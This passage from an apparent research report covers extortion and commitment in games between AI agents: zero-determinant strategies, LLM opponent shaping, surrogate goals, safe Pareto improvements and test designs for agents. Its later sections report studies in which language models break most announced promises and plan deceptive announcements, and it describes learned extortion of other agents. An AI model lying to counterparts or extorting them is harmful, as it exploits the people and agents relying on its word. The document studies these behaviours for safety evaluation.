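whatever the other player does. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the other player above the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

To achieve this, the extortioner looks only at the previous round. If that round paid the extortioner *x* and the other player *y*, it changes its probability of cooperating by *φ* × [(*x* − 1) − *χ*(*y* − 1)]. The starting point is 1 if it has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. The constant *φ* (phi) must be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. For a factor of 3, it can be at most 1/13, and Press and Dyson use half of that, 1/26:

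| Previous round | *x*, *y* | (*x* − 1) − 3(*y* − 1) | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The third column therefore also averages zero, which is the relation between the scores. Press and Dyson derived this result using a determinant that equals zero, so these are called zero-determinant strategies.

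If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, or about 3.73 on average. The other player earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, or about 1.91. The formulas give these scores for opponents that cooperate at fixed rates:

| How often the other player cooperates | Extortioner | Other player |
|---|---|---|
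| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The other player earns more by cooperating more, so an agent that adjusts its play to raise its own score drifts towards full cooperation. In Press and Dyson's simulations with a factor of 5, every such agent ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59, while the extortioner scored 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. Remembering more of the game or changing strategy quickly doesn't help the other player.

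A higher extortion factor weakens the other player's incentive to cooperate. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, while the other player's approaches 1, the score that player could get by always defecting.

As the table suggests, a tester can also run an agent against opponents that cooperate at several fixed rates and check whether its gains above 1 are a constant multiple of theirs. A real agent may fit this pattern only roughly, so the tester should look for a persistent imbalance instead of an exact match.

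### When the other side punishes

An opponent that only adapts treats the extortioner as part of the environment. Press and Dyson contrast it with one that has a "theory of mind", meaning it realises the extortioner could change its strategy in response. Such an opponent can defect in the hope of better terms. If it had been cooperating fully, defecting lowers its own payoff by about 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by about 2.73.

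Punishing an extortioner works only if it can still change its strategy in response. If its strategy is fixed, the punishment hurts both agents without changing that strategy. The extortioner's power therefore depends on commitment, as the threatener's does in the ransom game, and an operator can provide that commitment by deploying a fixed program.

People punish extortionate programs even when doing so lowers their own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a fixed program, without telling them what they were playing against. Half the students faced an extortionate program and half faced a generous one, which never aims to earn more than its partner. Against either program, students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

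The extortionate programs beat their human partners but earned less than the generous programs did:

| Program | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate (factor 3) | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate (factor 1.5) | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. Students who cooperated 10 percentage points less often against a strongly extortionate program earned €0.011 less per round and reduced the program's earnings by €0.029.

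The students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex as the extortionate ones and offered similar incentives. So a lack of time to learn that cooperation was profitable probably doesn't explain why they resisted extortion. More than half said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. A software agent has no such concern unless its training or instructions supply one, so the result doesn't show that AI agents would resist extortion.

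In other experiments, extortion did pay under certain conditions. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroy cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave some players a stronger position in a treatment where partners could be replaced. The 13 of these players who turned to extortion earned 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. The 16 who didn't earned 22.1. An agent that can easily switch suppliers holds similar power over a supplier that depends on it.

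How a principal rewards its agent also matters. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players who were offered a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. Extortionate players without the bonus earned less than generous players. A company that scores its negotiating agent on beating the other side, rather than on what the agent earns, may also end up with an agent that does not become more cooperative when punished.

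Extortioners also do badly against each other, because two fixed extortioners end up defecting and earning 1 each. A widely copied agent will often meet its own copies, so it would need to recognise them and treat them differently. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), any advantage from recognising copies is short-lived in an evolving population, because opponents evolve to counteract it.

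### Agents that learn to extort

An agent can learn to extort another without being programmed to do so, through opponent shaping, in which it learns to influence how the other agent learns. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA, 2018), calculates how the agent's actions will change its opponent's next update. LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule and accounts for only one update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) removes both restrictions by treating a series of the opponent's updates as one long game.

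Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the second approach to language models. Both agents ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. An ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such episodes, so it could learn how its play affected the learner's updates. It also saw a running count of past outcomes. These are average payoffs per round after training:

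| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated at first, then cooperated less while the learner kept cooperating, and finally almost stopped. This went beyond Press and Dyson's extortion, which leaves the victim with a reason to cooperate. The learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. In Chicken, which resembles the server game, two ordinary learners settled on either equilibrium, but the shaper always obtained the one it preferred. It did so by becoming the leader, which doesn't require a threat.

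Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, where two players do best by coordinating on the riskier option, ordinary learners received an average payoff of 1.30 each, while a shaper and its partner each received 3.96. The experiments used one small model that answered with single tokens and could not negotiate in words, so they don't show how larger models would behave in a conversation.

An agent can be vulnerable to extortion even if its parameters never change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, not language models, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They first trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, and it learned to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt during the game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The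 new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the way it adapted.

When Weis and colleagues trained two of the extortionate agents against each other, both became more cooperative. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during play, and training reinforced the change. This happened because the agents kept learning; extortioners with fixed strategies would have ended in mutual defection. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of learners and fixed strategies also came to cooperate, but they defected if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told them whom they were facing.

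This is evidence that pressure from extortion can lead to cooperation when both sides keep learning and can hurt each other equally. It gives little reassurance to a principal whose agent adapts to an extortioner that no longer learns. A simple safeguard would be to have the agent defect whenever its average payoff falls below 1, the amount it can guarantee itself. That would have stopped the shaper that left its opponent with 0.10, but not Press and Dyson's extortioner, because its victim earns 1.91.

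## Reducing the harm of threats that cannot be prevented

A designer can't always stop a threatener from committing first. The threatener may bind itself outside the platform, or the designer may have to allow conditional commitments because agents need them to make promises. The target's principal can still decide how its agent responds to threats, which affects how often others threaten the agent and how much it loses when a threat is carried out.

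### A known policy of refusal

Suppose a threatener in the ransom game must bind itself to "attack if refused" before it knows which target it will meet. If a share *r* of targets Refuse, the threatener collects 3 from each of the others and loses 1 attacking each refuser. On average it earns

3(1 − *r*) − *r* = 3 − 4*r*.

This is above zero only if *r* is below 75%. If more than three quarters of targets refuse, the threatener loses by binding itself. A self-interested threatener that knows this makes no threats, so nobody suffers an attack, including targets that would have paid.

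However, a refusal policy that only some targets adopt can do more harm than none. These are the totals for 100 targets:

| Targets that refuse | Threatener's total if it threatens everyone | Targets' total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 50 | 100 | 650 |
| 70 | 20 | 790 |
| 80 | −20, so it makes no threats | 0 |

The share of targets that must refuse also depends on the cost of attacking. For a ransom *D* and an attack cost *c*, this threshold is *D*/(*D* + *c*). With a ransom of 3, automation that cuts the attack cost from 1 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 75% to about 97%.

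A single principal can protect itself without waiting for others if threateners can see and believe its policy before they commit. But refusing a threatener that is already bound or can't read the policy brings an attack. As in the earlier calculation for an uncertain attack, always refusing is better than always paying only if fewer than 30% of threateners are already bound or can't read the policy. The principal could pay only those that are already bound, but this would reward threateners for binding themselves early.

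The agent also has to recognise which demands to refuse. Schelling's distinction between a threat and a warning helps in some cases. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries to a customer who doesn't pay is giving a warning, because it would want to stop them anyway. But a creditor that sues over a small debt may spend more than it recovers, so a legitimate penalty can have the same payoffs as a ransom. An agent that refused every demand backed by a penalty the other side would lose by imposing would ignore fines and contract penalties, and others could no longer rely on them to hold it to its promises.

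The earlier test, whether the target would have been better off never meeting the other side, identifies the ransom as extortion but doesn't determine what share of the server is fair. Two agents with different standards of fairness could each treat the other's demand as extortion and refuse it, as Kokotajlo's two systems did.

Language models don't necessarily have a sensible policy for responding to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in as much to pointless threats as to real ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the user suspends a campaign.

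### Surrogate goals

A principal can also make a threat less harmful without making its agent refuse more often. It can give the agent a surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann described in 2017 as an extra goal of preventing something that doesn't matter to the principal. For instance, the agent might treat the threatener burning 1 unit of its own money as if it were an attack costing the principal 10. The threatener can then say "pay me 3 or I will burn 1", and the agent responds exactly as it would to the real threat.

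Suppose the agent refuses real threats 40% of the time, and the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal:

| | Real threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent Pays: threatener, principal | 3, −3 | 3, −3 |
| If the agent Refuses: threatener, principal | −1, −10 | −1, 0 |
| Average: threatener, principal | 1.4, −5.8 | 1.4, −1.8 |

The surrogate goal reduces the principal's average loss by 4 because a threat carried out after the agent refuses to pay no longer harms the principal. It does not prevent extortion, so the principal still loses the ransom whenever the agent pays.

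The threatener must do at least as well with the surrogate threat as with the real one, because it decides which to make. If it lost more by burning money than by attacking, or if the surrogate worked less often, it would go back to threatening an attack. Even in the table, it has no reason to prefer the surrogate. The principal can give it a reason by making the agent refuse surrogate threats slightly less often, say 39% of the time. The threatener then earns 1.44 from the surrogate and 1.40 from the real threat, and the principal's average loss rises by only 0.03. The agent could instead refuse real threats more often, but the principal would suffer more attacks from threateners that overlooked the surrogate.

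A larger change in how often the agent concedes can make the surrogate goal fail to deflect real threats, or attract more threats. Once refusing no longer harms the principal, the principal may be tempted to have the agent refuse 90% of surrogate threats. The threatener would then lose 0.6 on average from the surrogate threat, so it would make the real one. If the agent instead refused only 10% of surrogate threats, the threatener would earn 2.6 instead of 1.4, and more threateners would approach this principal. If an agent already refuses 80% of real threats, threateners have no reason to approach it, and giving it a surrogate goal that it protects by paying 60% of the time would create one.

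A principal can adopt a surrogate goal without anyone else's agreement, but the threatener must believe that the agent treats threats against the surrogate like threats against what the principal actually values. If the threatener suspects that the agent has hidden instructions to ignore the surrogate, it has reason to keep using the real threat.

### Tests of surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money and a pointless threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost.

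The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one. They tried three main methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the corresponding real one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step used a separate conversation, so the model didn't know at the last step that the original threat was harmless.
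- **Fine-tuning** trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer real ones, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The procedure worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 scenarios produced usable answers.

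A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other decisions alone. An agent that tried to stop all burning of money, for example, would serve its principal poorly. In 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when it didn't. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step procedure.

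These results show that developers can make the target's side of a surrogate goal work in simple cases. The experiments didn't test whether threateners would choose the harmless threat, because no agent played the threatener. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target might instead call the police or run its own advertisements, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be. The researchers had to write prompts that made the models' normal responses more varied, since a model that never gives in would pass the test trivially.

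The tested models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. No one seems to have published comparable results for the frontier models of 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing severe conflict between AI systems, plans to test newer models on related questions. Its researchers report from informal use that current models mostly reason poorly about such arrangements, even with a lot of background.

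### Improvements that don't depend on a forecast

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents play that leave every side at least as well off as before, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, studied principals who leave a game to representatives. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the representatives would reach in game *G*, and *u*ᵢ the payoff of principal *i*. A new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

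*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every principal *i*, with certainty.

An ordinary compromise doesn't offer this certainty. A coin toss for the server gives each agent 2.5 on average, but a principal will reject the toss if it expects its agent to get 4 without it. If both principals expect 4, they can't agree on any compromise, even though at least one of them is wrong.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the alternative with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, with or without raising an army. A country with an army gains 5 against one without, which loses 5, so both always raise armies. The first country's payoff comes first:

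| | Both have armies | Neither has an army | How the representatives score the unarmed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries tell their representatives to choose only between the two unarmed options, but to score a clash of demands as badly as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, with the options renamed. If the representatives would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other result stays the same. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one, since otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

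The countries don't have to know how likely war was. If their representatives would have played the random equilibrium, each demanding a quarter of the time, war would have broken out in one case in 16. In that case, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

The argument relies on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be matched so that each player's payoffs in one are *m* times its payoffs in the other plus *b*, where *m* is positive. Language models may violate the second assumption. When given only a simple prompt, the models in the surrogate-goal tests responded quite differently to threats they had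 been told to treat as equivalent.

The same idea works for the server if the host can settle collisions. The agents still choose between Insist and Yield, and their principals still score a collision as 0. But when both Insist, the host gives one of them the server by coin toss, so one principal actually gets 4 and the other gets 1. If the agents play as before, each principal's average rises from 2 to 2.625.

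The agents have to care about the score, not about what their principals actually receive. Otherwise, Insisting would earn 2.5 against an Insister, compared with 1 for Yielding, and 4 against a Yielder, compared with 3 for Yielding. Both agents would then always Insist and average 2.5. A principal whose agent would previously have got 4 would be worse off, so the change would no longer be safe.

In some games, one principal can make the improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and work best when they choose the same project. The first robot always gains by stealing from the resource, so the second restricts its access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal and have it choose between projects as it would have before. The second robot then does better by allowing free access. With the payoffs in *Promises Made,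 Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), this commitment raises the payoffs from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 if both robots choose the first project, and from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 if both choose the second. Both owners also gain if the robots choose different projects.

A platform can apply the same test when it chooses its rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) proposes using safe improvements to compare sets of rules that each allow several equilibria.

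### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the idea to program games. It defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to both programs that leaves each player at least as well off, whatever the original programs were. In its main construction, called renegotiation, each new program first works out what the original programs would have done. If the result would have been wasteful and the other player's program also renegotiates, the two programs replace it with an outcome that is better for both players.

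For example, two AI systems could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They would make the same demands as before, so neither would gain or lose bargaining power, but they would avoid the destruction.

Both sides benefit if they use the same renegotiation, but each might still refuse to take part. If failed bargaining does less harm, an agent may demand more, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. The first is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The second is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of renegotiation. Researchers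 haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

The sides may also disagree about which improvement to use. If both programs would have Insisted on the server, A may propose that A gets it, while B proposes that B gets it. Either proposal is better for both sides than a collision, but if each side insists on its own proposal, they collide anyway. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each side prefers to take part in the same improvement, and that improvement leaves neither side worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the server game, each side would then get at least 1.

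Those results assume that the agents commit simultaneously, can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

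Few principals can prove how their agents score outcomes or what their programs would have done in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* therefore studies promises that others can check by watching what the agents do, and that courts or reputation could enforce.

Its main example is a token game. Two countries dispute a sea passage, and each can claim it with its navy or by announcement. They agree to settle the dispute as follows:

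1. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together.
2. A table they agreed beforehand turns the two words into a lottery over real actions.
3. They draw the result publicly and carry it out, so anyone can see whether they complied.

The papers replace each original payoff *v* with an average of 0.6*v* + 2:

| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the token game |
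|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First "announcement", second "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, which doesn't fit its formula. A fair coin toss between joint announcements and a naval clash gives −4. The other improvements come from actions the countries would normally avoid. If both claim the whole passage, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, a total of 7 instead of 5. If a lottery gives the first country the 8 two thirds of the time and the −1 otherwise, the countries' average payoffs are 5 and 2.

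Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider disarmament and default remapping. In disarmament, a player promises never to use certain actions. In default remapping, a player promises to replace whatever action it would otherwise have chosen. Remapping requires a credible record of that original choice, which a player could provide by announcing that it will follow the advice of a forthcoming public report.

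The measures differ in what they require:

| Measure | Instruction to the agent | What others must verify | Can one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal policy | Refuse whatever counts as a threat | That the agent will refuse | Yes |
| Surrogate goal | Treat a harmless threat like the real one | That it responds to both alike | Yes |
| New options and scoring | Choose from a shorter list, with a different score | The full instructions | In some games |
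| Renegotiation | Replace a wasteful result with a better one | The program, including its responses to other programs | No |
| Token game | Act out the result of the tokens | The actions taken | No |
| Disarmament | Never use certain actions | The actions taken | In some games |
| Default remapping | Replace the action it would have chosen | The original choice and the action taken | In some games |

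Requiring less verification also reduces what agents can achieve. A token game can't improve a two-player game that already has two or more efficient outcomes with different payoffs. The server game has three such outcomes, so no token game improves it.

In the server game, payments that depend on the outcome (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) don't produce a safe improvement if only the two principals pay each other. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes a scheme that does, by adding an outside investor. The agents still choose Insist or Yield, but their choices determine only the payments. The principals always share the server and earn 6 in total. They then pay each other so that each ends up with what the agents' choices would have earned them if carried out, and give the remainder to the investor. The investor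 receives 6 if both agents choose Insist, 1 if only one does, and nothing if both choose Yield.

If the investor expects random play, this claim is worth 2 on average. If the investor pays that much in advance, each principal receives 1 more whatever happens, and its average payoff rises from 2 to 3. The investor must have no way to influence play, and the principals must not learn the price until play is over, because the price could reveal what the investor expects. The principals must also be able to pay each other without losses, and they must make no other commitments before the sale.

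Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to see how often such methods help. Adding payments to token games made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder for the two sides to agree on which improvement to use, because they could now bargain over how to divide the gains.

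## Testing whether language-model agents keep and respect commitments

The calculations so far assume that an agent believes a binding commitment, ignores an empty one and chooses its best reply. Agents built on language models may not do this reliably, so a principal or platform needs to test them. An evaluator should measure four things separately:

1. How often does the agent do what it announced, both when it could gain by breaking its word and when it couldn't?
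2. Does the agent believe other agents' announcements?
3. When another agent is bound, does the tested agent choose its best reply?
4. Does it yield to threats, including threats that the other side is free to drop?

### A small test design

The server game can test the first three. The tested agent plays against a simple scripted program, so any mistake is the tested agent's own. One of them, the opener, announces Insist or Yield. The other, the responder, then makes a final choice. The evaluator varies three things:

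- whether the tested agent is the opener or the responder
- whether the responder sees the announcement
- whether the announcement binds the opener

If the announcement binds, the test software carries it out. Otherwise the opener can change its choice after seeing the responder's. Both sides know these rules. Self-interested agents that reason correctly would then play as follows:

| | Responder sees the announcement | Responder doesn't see it |
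|---|---|---|
| **Announcement binds** | Opener Insists and gets 4, responder Yields and gets 1 | Simultaneous play, worth 2 each on average if both randomize |
| **Opener can still change** | Responder Insists and gets 4, opener Yields and gets 1 | Responder Insists and gets 4, opener Yields and gets 1 |

If the opener can still change its choice, the responder is the real leader because it makes the first irreversible choice.

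To test whether the responder believes non-binding announcements, the scripted opener announces Insist in half the runs and Yield in the other half. A responder that understands the rules Insists either way. If a responder Yields whenever it hears "Insist", any opener can take the server from it without making a commitment.

To test whether the agent chooses best replies, the evaluator repeats this with a bound opener. The tested agent should now Yield to a bound Insister and Insist against a bound Yielder. An agent that Yields in both cases is accommodating its opponent whatever the opponent does.

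To test whether the agent keeps its word, the tested agent opens without being bound and the scripted responder chooses at random. Changing its choice then raises or lowers the agent's payoff by exactly 1:

| Agent announced | Responder chose | Payoff for keeping its word | Payoff for changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist | Yield | 4 | 3 |
| Insist | Insist | 0 | 1 |
| Yield | Yield | 3 | 4 |
| Yield | Insist | 1 | 0 |

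If the agent keeps its word only when that pays, other agents can ignore its announcements and look at its payoffs instead.

The ransom game tests how an agent responds to threats under the same eight conditions. The target does better by paying if the threatener is bound to attack after a refusal, and by refusing if the threatener can back down. An agent that pays in both cases is easy to exploit, but one that refuses in both may be following its principal's refusal policy, so the evaluator has to know that policy before scoring the answers. The evaluator should also include pointless threats, which often worked on the models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested.

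Two games with eight conditions each and 100 runs per condition come to 1,600 runs. A rate based on 100 runs has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so an evaluator who wants separate results for the four cases in the table above needs more runs. Using five wordings 20 times each is also better than using one wording 100 times, because a model may react to a particular phrase.

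### How often models break promises assigned to them

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from six developers on six games with three to five players. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its action once, in private, with no penalty for breaking its word. The results cover about 756 distinct scenarios per model. The researchers sampled each one five times and counted the most common answer.

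On average, the models broke 56.6% of the promises. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6% and GPT-5 at 63.9%. The researchers also classified each breach by its effect, assuming that the other players did what they had announced:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
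| The model gains and the group is worse off | 38.4% |
| The model doesn't gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

Many breaches in the top row are harmless. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, each player loses 5 if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, volunteers get 0 and everyone else gets 1. A player that promised to volunteer can gain 1 by backing out when another player has made the same promise, and the group still has a volunteer.

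The Public Goods game is a better test of whether a model will break a promise at others' expense. Each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, a contributed token returns only half a token to the contributor, so a player always gains by breaking a promise to contribute. GPT-5 broke almost all such promises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 50% and 60% of them, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

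The overall rate of 56.6% reflects the games as much as the models. An agent that believed all the other announcements and always chose its best reply would break its assigned promise in half of the scenarios with two possible actions and in about five sixths of those with six. That averages about 67% over the six games, close to GPT-5-mini's rate of 66.7%. The test therefore often forces a model to choose between keeping its promise and making its best reply, and the prompt told the models to maximise their payout.

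A low rate of broken promises doesn't prove honesty either. In the Weakest Link game, the group's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so a player should match the lowest effort the others announce. Qwen3-30B almost never broke a promise in this game, but it may have missed the better option. In the El Farol game, where players decide whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go, it broke at least 75% of its promises. Its answers were also unstable, with all five samples agreeing in 22.2% of its scenarios, compared with 92.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

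GPT-5.1 then rated 20,428 explanations the models gave for breaking a promise. For most models, most of these explanations showed little or no awareness of the breach. This is weak evidence about what the models had recognized, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

The researchers expect that a model willing to break an assigned promise would also break one it made itself. That is plausible but not certain, since a model might treat its own promise as more binding. It might also make a promise it already plans to break.

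### Planned breaches

To separate planned breaches from changes of mind, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent went through three stages:

1. It privately wrote down the action it intended to take and what it would announce.
2. It made its announcement, having seen those of the agents before it.
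3. It saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.

The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in the same six games. After each round, the agents saw the results and rated how much they trusted each other. The study ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times, which produced about 126,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

In groups of a single model, planned breaches outnumbered unplanned ones in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and game, and unplanned breaches were more common in four. In the remaining pairing, Claude in the Weakest Link game, the agents never broke an announcement. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. An evaluator can check for this by asking for a private plan in only half of the runs.

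No model was honest or dishonest in every game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15.3% in the Weakest Link game. A breach rate also doesn't show who is harmed. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. Each prefers the expensive dish whatever the others order, but they get 2 each if all order it and 3 each if all order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99.

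The rates also changed over repeated rounds, which a single-round test would not have shown. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement, but in the second they broke only 6%. They kept ordering the expensive dish, so they became more honest but not more cooperative. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's breach rate rose from 10% in the first round to about a third from the fourth round on.

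### When models from different developers meet

*When Agents Lie* also put one agent based on one model in a group with four based on another. These are the average payoffs per round in the Diner's Dilemma:

| Group | Lone agent, announcing first | Each of the other four | Lone agent, announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |
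| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 6.31 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 5.54 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. On this account, a Llama agent orders the cheap dish because the others say they will too, and then helps pay for the expensive dishes they order instead.

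The payoffs show that mixed groups can have consistent winners and losers, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. When a lone Llama agent announced first among four Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched its announcements 80% of the time. This gap doesn't establish that the Claude agents were more trusting, because an agent that always orders the expensive dish matches everyone who announces it. The server test avoids this problem by changing only the announcement. The pattern also reversed in one mixture, where two Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the three GPT agents in their group.

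The agents' trust ratings can also mislead. When Claude and GPT agents played together, both at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they said they would order the expensive one, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although everyone still earned 2. The ratings measured how well announcements predicted actions, so a platform shouldn't use them to decide whether an agent is safe to deal with.

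### Do models use the leader's advantage?

Announcements were not binding in either study, so neither shows how models behave as leaders or followers. *When Agents Lie* comes closest because it varies who announces first, but announcing early had no consistent benefit. In the Diner's Dilemma, announcing last helped a lone GPT agent among Llama agents but hurt a lone Llama agent.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) assigns language models the roles of leader and follower. The leader has private information and uses a prompt to write a message. The follower reads the message, reasons from its own prompt and acts. The paper applies this to targeted phishing emails, which don't bind their sender. It provides a way to model such encounters but doesn't measure how much a model gains by leading.

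Some indirect evidence suggests that models may respond poorly to another side's commitment. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, but the models tended to start at an extreme of the range of possible agreements and aim for a fixed point, regardless of their leverage. A follower that ignores leverage might Insist against a bound Insister. But bargaining power isn't the same as commitment, so this prediction needs a direct test.

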